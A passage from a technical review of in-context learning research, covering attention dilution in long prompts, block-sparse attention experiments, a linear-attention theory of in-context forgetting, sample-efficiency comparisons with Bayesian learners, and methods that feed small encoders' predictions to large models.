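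Dilution may become a larger problem in much longer prompts. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document among about a million tokens to dilution, and examines two kinds of remedy. One multiplies every attention score by a constant s times the logarithm of the number of items, N. If the right item's score exceeds its competitors' by g, its advantage in exp(score) becomes N raised to the power s × g, which grows at least as fast as the number of competitors when s × g is at least 1. The other remedy uses the model's early layers to score the documents and restricts the later layers to the 256 with the highest scores.

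Hayase and Karakida show that when attention is sharpened beyond a critical level, it collapses onto very few tokens. This suits a search for one document but could hurt performance on tasks where the model must combine many demonstrations.

### How much the examples need to read of one another

Like the query, each demonstration attends to the demonstrations before it, so its keys and values depend on them. The number it attends to grows with its position, from none for the first demonstration to all the others for the last.

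In *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this imbalance by turning a prompt with demonstrations 1, 2, 3, 4 into one with 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4, so that even the first could attend to copies of the later ones. A sliding window kept each demonstration from attending to an earlier copy of itself, since the model could then have repeated the label. To make the models depend on the examples, the researchers replaced meaningful labels such as "positive" with unrelated words.

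With four demonstrations, the full method raised LLaMA-65B's average accuracy on six classification tasks from 59.83% to 64.96%. Repeating the demonstrations without the sliding window raised it to only 60.18%. Letting tokens in the demonstrations attend to both earlier and later tokens gave about 45%, little better than the 43% expected from guessing, because the model had been trained to attend only to earlier tokens.

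The benefit disappeared as prompts grew. On a test of film reviews, all the methods did about equally well at around 16 demonstrations. At that length, the average demonstration in an ordinary prompt can already attend to seven or eight others. Plain repetition then lost 12 points between 24 and 30 demonstrations and another 25 by 40.

Gong and colleagues attribute the collapse to copied labels and to the model's difficulty with long text. A simpler explanation is that the prompt no longer fit in LLaMA's context window. Ahmed and colleagues could fit 48 demonstrations from the same dataset into that window. Repetition turns 24 demonstrations into 47 and 30 into 59, so the collapse began at about the point where the prompt would have overflowed the window.

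Bertsch and colleagues tested how far attention among demonstrations can be restricted before accuracy drops. They divided the prompt into blocks and let each demonstration attend only to the earlier examples in its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block of the prompt. The query could still attend to everything. On Banking-77, a long-context version of Llama-2 with blocks of 50 examples kept 95% of the accuracy it had with full attention.

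The researchers conclude that long prompts help mainly because the model can find examples relevant to the query, rather than because it combines the whole set into a better rule. If the model had to combine the examples into a rule as it read them, cutting most of the connections between them should have hurt performance more.

However, with blocks of 50, the last example in a prompt can still attend directly to up to 199 others. Information can also travel indirectly, moving two blocks further in each layer. It can cross a prompt of 500 examples in five layers, and the model has 32. The experiment shows that examples don't need direct attention over long distances, but it doesn't show that the model processes them independently.

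Blocks of fewer than ten examples brought accuracy close to zero, probably because a demonstration becomes useful only after the model has seen enough others to recognize the pattern. From a single message followed by "card arrival", the model can't tell that the phrase is a category. After a dozen similar pairs, it can link the phrase to the message before it and store that link where the query can attend to it. With blocks of one, each demonstration attends to at most three others, so the model interprets almost every example in the prompt poorly. Adding more of these examples didn't help, and the model did better with one small block than with many.

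The number of examples read can't be the whole explanation, as a test with 500 Banking-77 demonstrations in blocks of 50 shows.

| Blocks each example could read besides its own | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All earlier blocks | 80.04% |
| None | 18.72% |
| The previous block | 51.16% |
| The first block | 62.15% |
| The first and the previous block | 75.12% |
| The first and the two previous blocks | 77.51% |

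Accuracy was only 18.72% when blocks were fully isolated, even though each example could still attend to up to 49 others. Attending to the first block helped more than attending to the previous one, although both contain 50 examples. Models tend to attend heavily to the opening tokens of a text, whatever those tokens contain, and perform badly when they cannot attend to them. Gong and colleagues saw the same effect with a single token. When their sliding window excluded the marker that opens the text, LLaMA-65B's accuracy fell from 64.96% to 32.20%, which is below chance.

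*Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on five datasets with about 30,000 tokens of demonstrations. Average accuracy was 84% with full attention and 82% when examples could attend to the first block and the two previous ones. It dropped to 27% when they could attend to only the first block besides their own, and to 9% when blocks were isolated from each other.

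The contents of each block also matter. In a version of the method that used only the most relevant blocks for each query, Xiao and colleagues got 82.0% on Banking-77 with random blocks and 69.6% with blocks of similar examples. This is consistent with ordinary prompts, where sorting examples by category also hurts performance.

### Looking up examples or combining them

Bertsch and colleagues saw accuracy rise when they added blocks of at least ten examples. This would happen whether the query copies the closest match or combines evidence from many examples, so block attention doesn't show which one occurs.

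Further results from Xiao and colleagues favor searching for relevant examples, at least in classification. With a pool of about 90,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 91% whether it read all the demonstrations or only the 30% most similar to the query. The other 70% evidently added little but did no measurable harm, even though removing them would roughly triple the query's share of attention in the equal-score calculation.

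*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) studied the attention heads that build a function vector, an internal summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. It found that these heads divide their attention differently when the examples can attend to one another. When some examples were ambiguous, the heads' attention shifted toward the clear ones. With ordinary examples, it shifted toward earlier ones, and the shift was stronger with ten examples than with three. If the model simply forgot early examples as the prompt grew, attention would shift toward later ones instead.

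Some tasks do require combining examples. *MIR-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can work out complicated patterns from many examples, compared prompts of up to 2,048 different examples with prompts of the same length that repeated only 16 examples. For most of the five models, the different examples worked better, and their advantage grew with prompt length up to 512 examples, so the models were learning from more than a few of them. Beyond that, the advantage shrank, even for a Gemini model with a context window of two million tokens.

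The benchmark's explanation is that too much information distracts the model as it tries to combine the examples. The shrinking advantage is consistent with that, but it could also mean that the models had already learned as much of the pattern as they could from the first few hundred examples. Adding neutral text to a prompt of 512 examples would help separate the two explanations, because it would lengthen the prompt without adding more examples to combine.

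## Mathematical models of learning from long prompts

*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, by Guangyu Li, Meng Ding and Lijie Hu (2026), derives a formula for exactly how much each demonstration contributes to a model's answer when the prompt contains several tasks in a row. The formula applies to a much simpler model than a full-sized language model, for which nobody can write down the contributions exactly.

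### Several regression tasks in one prompt

Each task is a linear regression. An input x is a list of d random numbers, and the correct output is y = w·x, where w is a hidden list of d coefficients specific to that task. The prompt contains M examples of the first task and a query, then M examples of the second task and a query, and so on. The model has to infer each task's w from the examples.

The model is a single layer of masked linear attention, in which each position attends only to earlier positions. The layer has no softmax, but it divides its sum by the number of positions it attends to, so each new example still reduces the weight of the others.

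After training, the layer multiplies each example's input by its output, averages these products over all the examples it has read, adjusts the average for the spread of the inputs, and takes the dot product of the result with the query. This works well for one task, because the adjusted average gets closer to w as examples accumulate. With several tasks, all the products go into the same average, which ends up near the mean of the tasks' coefficients.

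Li, Ding and Hu prove that the expected squared error on a new query for task t, the latest in the prompt, has three parts:

error = irreducible error + variance + bias

variance = M/(t²(M+1)²) × [tr(V₁Γ⁻²Λ) + … + tr(VₜΓ⁻²Λ)]

bias = (b − a)ᵀΛ(b − a)

The irreducible error is what the best linear rule would still get wrong. It is zero here because the outputs are exactly linear.

The variance comes from the limited number of examples. Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how much each number in x varies and how the numbers vary together. Vₛ is the covariance matrix of the products y × x in task s, and tr(·) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In training, the layer learns the matrix Γ = Λ + Λ/N + tr(Λ)I/N, where N is the number of examples in each training prompt and I is the identity matrix.

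The bias comes mainly from the other tasks. The vector a holds the best coefficients for task t, and b holds the average coefficients that the layer produces. If μₛ is the average of y × x in task s, then b = M/(t(M+1)) × Γ⁻¹(μ₁ + … + μₜ).

The formulas become much simpler if the numbers in x are independent with a variance of 1 and the prompts are long, both in training and in use:

variance ≈ (d+1)M/(t²(M+1)²) × (‖w₁‖² + … + ‖wₜ‖²)

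bias ≈ ‖(w₁ + … + wₜ)/t − wₜ‖²

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. The variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M, but the bias doesn't depend on M, so adding examples of every task can't remove it.

### Two unrelated tasks

Suppose the prompt contains two tasks, each with ten coefficients, and the two coefficient vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, so knowing one reveals nothing about the other. For the second task, the variance is 5.5M/(M+1)² and the bias is the squared length of (w₁ − w₂)/2, which is 0.5. The table compares their sum with the same layer's error when the prompt contains only the second task.

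| Examples per task | Variance | Bias | Total error | Total error without the first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Always answering zero would give an error of 1, so with ten examples the layer has learned almost nothing, and the first task raises its error only a little. With 100 examples, the first task multiplies the error by five.

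An earlier task can also help, because it doubles the number of examples in the average and so halves the variance. Whether this outweighs the bias depends on the angle between the two coefficient vectors. In this case, with ten examples per task, the earlier task helps if the angle is less than about 85°, but with 100 examples per task, the angle must be less than about 27°. The more examples a model has of the task it needs, the more closely related other material must be to help.

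### Forgetting with every example still in the prompt

The paper's theorem on forgetting concerns a query about an earlier task after the model has read all T tasks. The layer divides its sum by t(M+1) just after task t, and by T(M+1) + 1 at the end of the prompt. Examples from the first t tasks are still in the sum, but each counts for less, and examples from later tasks count as much as they do.

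With two tasks of 100 examples each, a first-task example's weight falls from 1/101 to 1/203, and every second-task example also has a weight of 1/203. The layer's estimate moves from near w₁ to about halfway between w₁ and w₂. This is forgetting in context because the first-task examples lose half their influence, but the layer loses no information, since all the examples are still in the prompt. It gives every example the same weight regardless of age, whereas the discounted filter fitted to coin flips and die rolls weakens the oldest evidence most.

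Li, Ding and Hu describe their measure of forgetting as the increase in error on an earlier task. However, their formula averages the squared difference between the model's earlier and later predictions for the same query, without using the correct answer. The two quantities can differ greatly, as they do for the orthogonal tasks.

| Examples per task | Error on the first task before the second | Error after the second | Formal measure of forgetting |
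|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

With ten examples per task, the second task changes the predictions a great deal but makes them no worse on average, because they were already poor. The formal measure is nevertheless higher than with 100 examples, where the second task actually makes the predictions worse.

The theorem also contradicts part of the paper's own discussion. Li, Ding and Hu write that similar later tasks make forgetting worse and that unrelated ones do almost no harm. But in long prompts with the simple inputs used above, their formula reduces to

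forgetting ≈ ((T − t)/T)² × ‖average w of the later tasks − average w of tasks 1 to t‖²

This is zero if the later tasks are identical to the earlier ones and grows as they diverge. Two orthogonal tasks give 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The first factor explains why early tasks are affected most, because more tasks follow them.

### Tests on trained transformers

A formula for one layer of linear attention may not describe a full transformer, so Li, Ding and Hu also tested a transformer with GPT-2's design and about 9.5 million weights. They trained it on regression problems, then gave it five tasks in a row. Error on the first task fell steadily as they added examples. On later tasks, it peaked at a few examples per task before falling again. At a fixed prompt length, error rose with the angle between the tasks' coefficient vectors, as the formula predicts. The peak fits the formula less well, because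 for two orthogonal tasks of equal length the formula predicts that error only falls as examples are added.

In sparse regression, where most coefficients are zero, error on the third, fourth and fifth tasks jumped as the prompts grew. The table shows errors scaled from 0, the lowest for this kind of task, to 1, the highest. The number in brackets is how many examples and queries the prompt contained up to that point.

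| Examples per task | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.29 (16) | 0.36 (24) | 0.32 (32) | 0.33 (40) |
| 9 | 0.30 (20) | 0.30 (30) | 0.32 (40) | 0.85 (50) |
| 11 | 0.28 (24) | 0.30 (36) | 0.77 (48) | 0.91 (60) |
| 13 | 0.25 (28) | 0.71 (42) | 0.87 (56) | 0.92 (70) |
| 19 | 0.23 (40) | 0.86 (60) | 1.00 (80) | 0.99 (100) |

Li, Ding and Hu attribute the sharp increases to bias from mismatched tasks, but prompt length may be the cause instead. The numbers in brackets show that error is low whenever the model has processed 40 items or fewer and high whenever it has processed 42 or more, no matter how many tasks came before. Transformers often fail in this way when a prompt is longer than any in their training. Testing the model on 50 examples of a single task would show whether length alone caused the increases.

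Length doesn't explain the results for a harder kind of task, in which a small neural network generates the outputs. Error on the fifth task, measured on a separate scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.72 with one example per task to 0.97 with five, although the model had read only 30 items by then. Error on the first task fell from 0.53 to 0.30 over the same range, so interference is a more likely cause.

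### Sentiment and news topics in one prompt

The paper's last experiment used a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and two unrelated classification tasks. The prompt contained sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, followed by the same number of news items, labelled World, Sport, Business or Science. The final query came from one of the two tasks. The table compares accuracy with the mixed prompt and with a prompt containing only examples from the query's task.

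| Examples per task | Sentiment, alone | Sentiment, after topic examples | Topic, alone | Topic, after sentiment examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.934 | 0.472 | 0.736 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.468 | 0.702 | 0.630 |
| 5 | 0.948 | 0.496 | 0.716 | 0.670 |
| 19 | 0.922 | 0.536 | 0.668 | 0.684 |

A single topic example cut sentiment accuracy in half, from 0.934 to 0.472. With 19 examples of each task, accuracy was still only 0.536. A prompt with two short demonstrations is far below the model's length limit, so distance can't explain why the first one lost its effect.

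Qwen's accuracy of 0.472 is close to what guessing between two labels would give. It seems more likely that the model labelled many of the reviews with a news topic than that it answered every query with "positive" or "negative", which would mean that one news item had destroyed its ability to tell a good review from a bad one. If it did use news topics, it was confused about which task to do and could still have known how to do both.

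The paper's appendix has no breakdown of the wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the model confused the tasks. The prompt named the task immediately before the final query, as in "Task 1: Sentiment Analysis", so any confusion arose despite a clear label. The researchers let the model write up to 32 tokens and searched the text for category names, so "Business" and a wrong "negative" would both count as errors. Counting the topic labels among those errors or restricting the output to the two sentiment labels would answer the question.

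The trend in Qwen's accuracy doesn't fit Li, Ding and Hu's theorem well, although they take the lasting drop on sentiment as confirmation of it. In the two-task calculation, including another task does more harm as examples are added, because the variance disappears and the bias remains. But when Qwen was given 19 examples per task instead of one, its loss on sentiment fell from 46 points to 39 and its loss on topics disappeared. Apparently, more examples helped Qwen separate the tasks, which a layer that averages everything can't do.

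### Prompts with only one task

In their lay summary, Li, Ding and Hu present the result as a reason language models may "forget" when one conversation combines many tasks. The result doesn't explain why accuracy would fall in a prompt with a single task. If every example follows the same rule, all the coefficient vectors are equal, and the bias from other tasks is zero. That leaves only the variance, which more examples always reduce.

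The theory could still apply by analogy when one dataset contains several kinds of problem. Geometry questions that need different procedures are in some ways like separate tasks, and a model that blended the procedures would do badly on all the questions. But the theorem doesn't show that language models blend procedures, and most language models can use a question's content to decide which examples are relevant.

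Even a fairly simple form of attention can avoid the problem. *Gating is Weighting* (Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues, 2025) analyzes gated linear attention, a family that includes the language-model designs Mamba and RWKV. These models keep a running summary of the prompt. Before adding each new example, they multiply the summary by a gate, which is a number or set of numbers computed from the current token. An example's final weight is the product of all the gates after it. If all the gates are equal, the weights are the same as in the discounted filter.

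Because the gates depend on the text, the model can keep them near 1 within a task and drop one to nearly 0 where the task changes. In the two-task case, this would remove the first task's examples from the average and reduce the bias to zero. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, gated attention outperforms ungated attention on prompts that mix related and unrelated tasks. The interference in Li, Ding and Hu's theorem therefore comes from weighting all the examples equally, which attention doesn't have to do. But closing a gate also erases the first task from the summary, so the model would do badly if a later query returned to that task.

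### Comparing a transformer with an ideal learner

Even when all the examples belong to one task, a model may learn less from each than it could. Joo and Klabjan (2025) measured this shortfall in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*. Each prompt was a curve-fitting problem whose outputs came from a hidden function, with random noise added. The function combined sine and cosine waves of up to ten frequencies in random proportions, and the model had to infer the number of frequencies and their proportions.

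Because the researchers had generated the problems themselves, they could compute the prediction with the lowest possible expected error given the examples. They used Bayesian model averaging, which fits one curve for each of the ten possible numbers of frequencies and averages the curves' predictions. Each prediction is weighted by the probability, given the examples so far, that its curve has the correct number of frequencies.

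The researchers then asked how many examples each method needed to bring its error down to a target r:

performance ratio = examples the transformer needs to reach r ÷ examples the ideal method needs to reach r

A ratio of 1 means the transformer needs only as many examples as the ideal method. If the ideal method needs 40 examples and the transformer needs 58, the ratio is 1.45. This inefficiency is hard to see on an ordinary error curve, because two curves can be close in height even when one needs many more examples to reach a given error.

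They trained nine GPT-2-style transformers, one for each combination of signal strength and noise, with the same dimensions as Li, Ding and Hu's larger model. The training prompts had 50 examples, and the test prompts had up to 100. To choose comparable targets, they ranked the errors that the transformer reached at different prompt lengths from easiest to hardest. The average ratio was at most 1.1 for the easiest 30% of targets, about 1.2 at the 70% mark and about 1.45 for the hardest targets. The transformer needed 19 examples on average to reach the target at the 30% mark.

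The transformer's error still fell as examples were added, so its performance neither saturated nor declined. It also doesn't seem to have discounted old examples strongly. With the discount factors fitted to most of the language models on coin flips, its error would have stopped falling after a few dozen examples at most.

Joo and Klabjan also compared the transformer with simpler statistical methods that pick a single number of frequencies instead of averaging over all ten. On the easiest targets, the transformer needed the fewest examples in all nine settings. On hard targets, the simpler methods did better. In about a fifth of cases, the transformer couldn't reach the target even with three times as many examples as the best simpler method.

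Much of the inefficiency appeared in prompts longer than those used in training. On average, 50 examples corresponds to the 60% mark, where the ratio was no more than about 1.2. Joo and Klabjan point out that efficiency was already falling before that length, and that the error curves had no visible break there except in two of the noisier settings. This is good evidence that excess length isn't the whole cause, but the figure of 1.45 applies to transformers working beyond their training lengths.

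### Why a small gap costs many examples

To explain the falling efficiency, Joo and Klabjan divide the transformer's avoidable error after t examples into two parts:

avoidable error(t) = Bayes risk(t) + excess risk(t)

The Bayes risk is the error that even the ideal method makes because t examples don't fully determine the function, and it falls as t grows. The excess risk is the additional error the transformer makes because it doesn't match the ideal method. Both are measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far a predicted probability distribution is from the true one.

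The main assumption is that, beyond some prompt length, the transformer's excess risk never falls below a fixed amount Δ. To reach an error of q, the transformer therefore needs enough examples to bring the Bayes risk down to q − Δ or less, while the ideal method only needs enough to bring it down to q. The difference in the number of examples is small when q is large, but the number the transformer needs grows without limit as q approaches Δ.

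As a rough illustration, Joo and Klabjan suppose the Bayes risk is C/√t for some constant C. The ideal method then needs C²/q² examples, and the transformer needs at least C²/(q − Δ)². The table uses C = 1 and Δ = 0.02, values chosen only to show the pattern.

| Target error q | Examples for the ideal method | Minimum for the transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25 | 31 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 157 | 1.6 |
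| 0.05 | 400 | 1,112 | 2.8 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | cannot reach it | none |

Their general theorem doesn't depend on this particular curve. It uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To make up for Δ, the transformer needs at least enough extra examples for their information about the next output to exceed Δ. Later examples usually add less new information because they repeat what earlier ones showed, so making up for the same Δ takes more and more of them. The minimum number of extra examples can stay constant only if a single example always adds at least Δ of new information, or if the amount each new example adds hardly diminishes.

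The argument is sound, but the theorem doesn't prove that Δ is greater than zero. If Δ = 0, the assumption is true of any model and the theorem implies no loss of efficiency. The evidence for a positive Δ comes from the experiments, in which the gap between the transformer's predictions and the ideal ones levelled off after a few examples, then widened sharply once prompts were much more than twice as long as those in training. Joo and Klabjan call the inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning, but a pattern in small transformers can't establish that.

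Making the model up to three times larger in each dimension, or training it on prompts of up to 200 examples, reduced the excess risk, but the excess still didn't approach zero as examples were added. Even the largest model was tiny compared with commercial ones, and all the models learned only to fit curves.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, give a more optimistic result for the same kind of gap. They also split the error into an unavoidable part and a gap between the model and the ideal predictor, using squared error. For a transformer that gives every example equal attention, they prove that the gap, averaged over prompt lengths, is at most on the order of

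m^(−2α/D) + m/(pN) + 1/N

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of training prompts, p is the number of examples in each, and m is the number of features the model computes from an example. D is the number of values in one example, counting its output, and α describes how smooth the ideal predictor is. With enough features and enough training prompts, the gap can be as small as desired.

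This doesn't contradict Joo and Klabjan's assumption, because the bound describes the effect of more training. It doesn't show that the gap in a finished model shrinks as a user adds examples, and it covers only prompts up to the training length. But if training can make Δ very small, the loss of efficiency may not matter unless a user needs extremely low error.

Wakayama and Suzuki's training data mix several types of task, but each prompt contains only one, so every example in it is relevant. Equal attention to the examples therefore does no harm, although it caused the interference in Li, Ding and Hu's model. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the ideal predictor's uncertainty about the type of task disappears exponentially fast as examples are added. After that, the unavoidable error depends only on how hard the task is.

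Joo and Klabjan's ratio would be useful for real datasets, but nobody knows how well an ideal learner would do on Banking-77 with 500 or 5,000 examples. When accuracy on Banking-77 levels off, the model may be using the examples inefficiently, or further examples may add little new information.

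## Giving the model a small trained model's prediction

A large model can benefit from labelled examples that aren't in its prompt. A developer trains a small model on all the examples, runs it on each new query, and puts its prediction in the large model's prompt. For the bank, the prompt would contain the customer's message and a line such as "A trained classifier suggests: card arrival (confidence 0.93)". That line is about twenty tokens long whether the small model was trained on a hundred messages or a million.

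The small model is usually an encoder such as BERT, RoBERTa or ELECTRA. An encoder is a transformer that reads a whole text at once and outputs a probability for each category instead of writing an answer. Its confidence is the probability of the category it chooses. Two methods from 2023, SuperICL and SuperContext, popularized the idea when the large models they used could take in only 4,096 tokens.

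### SuperICL, step by step

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced SuperICL (Super In-Context Learning) in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on a task's full training set, then drew 32 training examples at random and recorded RoBERTa's prediction and confidence for each. The prompt listed each example with its prediction, confidence and correct label, followed by the query with RoBERTa's prediction and confidence. GPT-3.5 then supplied the final label.

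The paper's example comes from MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that either mean the same thing or don't. Shortened and reworded, the prompt looks like this:

```
A: An agent didn't know if police would charge the man.
B: An agent said the man was carrying no weapon.
RoBERTa's answer: same meaning (51% confident)
Correct answer: different meaning

A: One county reported five more West Nile cases.
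B: Counties had reported 103 West Nile cases so far.
RoBERTa's answer: different meaning (98% confident)
Correct answer: different meaning

A: Muhammad may be a witness at Malvo's hearing.
B: Malvo will be a witness at Muhammad's hearing.
RoBERTa's answer: same meaning (82% confident)
Correct answer:
```

RoBERTa gets one of the first two pairs wrong with low confidence and the other right with high confidence. For the last pair, GPT-3.5 overrode the prediction and answered that the meanings differ. When asked why, it wrote that the sentences were about different people. The answer is sensible but the explanation is imprecise, because both sentences name both men and differ in who testifies at whose hearing.

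On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, GPT-3.5 averaged 81.32 with 32 ordinary examples, RoBERTa averaged 88.68 by itself, and the combination, SuperICL, averaged 89.90. RoBERTa alone therefore accounts for 7.36 of the 8.58 points that SuperICL gained over ordinary prompting. However, SuperICL's eight listed scores average 87.5, not 89.90, so the individual task results are a safer guide. SuperICL beat RoBERTa by 2.94 points on MRPC, but by less than 0.7 on MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), SST-2 (film reviews) and several other tasks.

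To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, Xu and colleagues removed them in turn.

| What GPT-3.5 received | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 80.80 | 91.39 | 60.05 |
| Everything except the prediction for the query | 81.23 | 92.43 | 65.69 |
| Everything except the confidence scores | 88.75 | 96.67 | 83.09 |
| Everything except the examples | 88.89 | 96.44 | 83.59 |
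| Everything | 89.31 | 96.79 | 86.03 |
| RoBERTa alone, for comparison | 88.68 | 96.44 | 83.09 |

Without the prediction for the query, accuracy fell almost to the level of ordinary prompting. On MRPC, most of the gain over RoBERTa required both the examples and the confidence scores, possibly because GPT-3.5 used the examples to determine how much to rely on a prediction of a given confidence. GPT-3.5 also tended to override RoBERTa when RoBERTa's confidence was low.

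### How much overriding can add

The combined system can beat the small model only by overriding its mistakes. Suppose the large model overrides a share o of the predictions, and a share c of those overrides are right. If the task has two possible answers, every wrong override replaces a correct prediction, so

gain in accuracy = o × (2c − 1)

On MRPC, GPT-3.5 overrode 12.5% of RoBERTa's predictions and was right in 64.71% of those cases. The formula gives a gain of 3.7 points, reasonably close to the 2.94 in the main results. On MNLI, GPT-3.5 overrode only 0.22% of predictions, which can't raise accuracy by more than 0.22 points, yet the reported gain is 0.63, so the two figures can't describe the same run. Across five random sets of examples, the gain on MNLI ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 points, and the main result used the best of the five. The gain on MRPC ranged from 1.22 to 4.90 points,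 which makes the MRPC improvement more convincing.

Using a better small model raised the score on MRPC more than adding GPT-3.5 did. DeBERTa V3-Large, a newer encoder, scored 90.44 by itself, while RoBERTa and GPT-3.5 together scored 86.03. Adding GPT-3.5 to DeBERTa raised its score by half a point. One of the paper's peer reviewers called the improvement over RoBERTa "relatively minor" and noted that the results depended heavily on the small model.

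That dependence lowered accuracy on ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool language models. RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, got 30.78% of them right, slightly worse than guessing among three answers. GPT-3.5 scored 54.69% with ordinary examples, but 47.44% when the prompt included RoBERTa's predictions. The examples came from MNLI, where RoBERTa is usually right, so they didn't show that it would fail on ANLI. They also came from RoBERTa's training data, which probably made it look more accurate than it would be on new data. Using examples that the small model wasn't trained on would correct this second problem.

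A weak large model can also lower accuracy. In a test of 15 languages, adding GPT-3.5 to an encoder trained only on English examples raised average accuracy from 73.03% to 74.11%. But in Urdu, GPT-3.5's weakest language, accuracy fell from 63.57% to 57.90%.

### SuperContext and unfamiliar data

A small model often does worse on text from a new source, and a large model's broader training might help there. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-Context Learners*, using a similar method, SuperContext. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-large on one dataset for each task and tested it on others. For sentiment, they trained it on film-review sentences from SST-2 and tested it on reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. The table gives average scores over 15 test sets.

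| What the system used | ChatGPT | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 66.67 | 55.92 |
| Large model with 16 examples | 72.28 | 58.54 |
| Large model with ELECTRA's prediction and confidence | 80.05 | 73.89 |
| The same, with 16 examples | not reported | 79.08 |
| ELECTRA alone | 79.86 | 76.84 |

ELECTRA has two scores because the two columns use different samples of the test data. With ELECTRA's prediction, ChatGPT scored almost eight points higher than with 16 examples, and its prompt was about 30 times shorter. But ELECTRA alone scored 79.86, so ChatGPT added only 0.19 points.

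Without the confidence scores, ChatGPT seems to have copied ELECTRA almost every time. Its results matched ELECTRA's to two decimal places on seven of the eight tasks and were ten points worse on the other, MNLI. With the confidence scores, it overrode 3.02% of ELECTRA's predictions, and 57.88% of those overrides were right. It overrode predictions most often on QNLI, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question. It changed 15.11% of the predictions there, but only 50.81% of those changes were right. By the formula above, overrides at that rate and accuracy should add about 0.24 points, and the reported gain was 0.25.

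Llama 2's apparently better result is poor evidence that a large model improves on a small one. Llama 2 beat ELECTRA by 2.24 points on average, but all of this gain came from two of the fifteen test sets, those for paraphrases, where the average rose from 37.59 to 54.63. ELECTRA's 37.59 is suspiciously low for a task with two answers, and it scored 63.60 on the larger sample used with ChatGPT. Llama 2 also overrode only 2.05% of the paraphrase predictions, according to the paper's appendix, which is too few to produce a 17-point improvement.

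Yang and colleagues also tested whether a small model could stop a large one from inventing answers. They used SQuAD 2.0, which contains questions about short passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. With suggested answers from RoBERTa-large, ChatGPT's accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 32.35% to 54.65%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 79.35% to 60.71%. The overall share of exactly correct answers rose by less than two percentage points.

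A model that always declined to answer would get every unanswerable question right, so an improvement on those alone doesn't show better judgment. ChatGPT also broke the required output format more often when given the suggestions, which may explain part of its lower score on answerable questions. The comparison doesn't include a score for RoBERTa alone, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT's final answers were better than the suggested ones.

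### The claim about forgetting

Yang and colleagues conclude that ordinary in-context learning "faces the forgetting problem". They base this on asking the models which of the 16 examples in a prompt influenced each answer. ChatGPT named the second example more than 35,000 times and the last only about 5,000 times. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, named examples near the beginning and end more often than those in the middle.

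A model can name an example that had no effect on its answer, or leave out one that did. Deleting the example and checking whether the answer changes would be a better test. If ChatGPT's reports are accurate, they are the opposite of what forgetting earlier examples would produce, because it named the early ones most. They resemble the preference for early values that Chattaraj and Raj found in recall tests. InstructGPT's pattern is closer to the one in *Lost in the Middle*, but results from a prompt with 16 short examples are weak evidence about prompts with hundreds.

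Forgetting isn't needed to explain why SuperContext beat ordinary prompting, either. ELECTRA had learned from entire training sets, while ChatGPT saw 16 examples. ChatGPT alone also scored only 43.23 on QQP, a task of judging whether two questions are duplicates, where guessing would score about 50. Adding 16 examples raised its score to 74.24, so the original score probably came more from confusion about the task or the required answers than from an inability to compare two questions. Testing for forgetting would have required giving both models the same examples, which a 4,096-token window didn't allow.

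### Pairing small models with newer large ones

The most informative later test, in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (Beno, 2025), used more capable large models. The models labelled reviews as negative, neutral or positive, and ELECTRA was trained on 102,097 reviews. The table gives macro F1, the average of the three labels' F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Large model | Small model | Small model alone | Large model alone | Together |
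|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | ELECTRA Base | 79.14 | 79.41 | 82.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ELECTRA Large | 82.76 | 79.41 | 83.80 |
| GPT-4o | ELECTRA Large | 82.76 | 79.97 | 83.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | ELECTRA Base | 79.14 | 86.70 | 81.06 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | ELECTRA Large | 82.76 | 86.79 | 84.03 |

The largest gain came from combining GPT-4o-mini and ELECTRA Base, which were almost equally accurate. Together they scored three points more than either did alone, so they must have made different mistakes. The gain for GPT-4o over ELECTRA Large was only 0.43 points, less than ELECTRA's variation between runs. Adding similar reviews or ELECTRA's probabilities to the prompt didn't raise the overall score above that of ELECTRA's label alone, although confidence scores had been important in both earlier methods.

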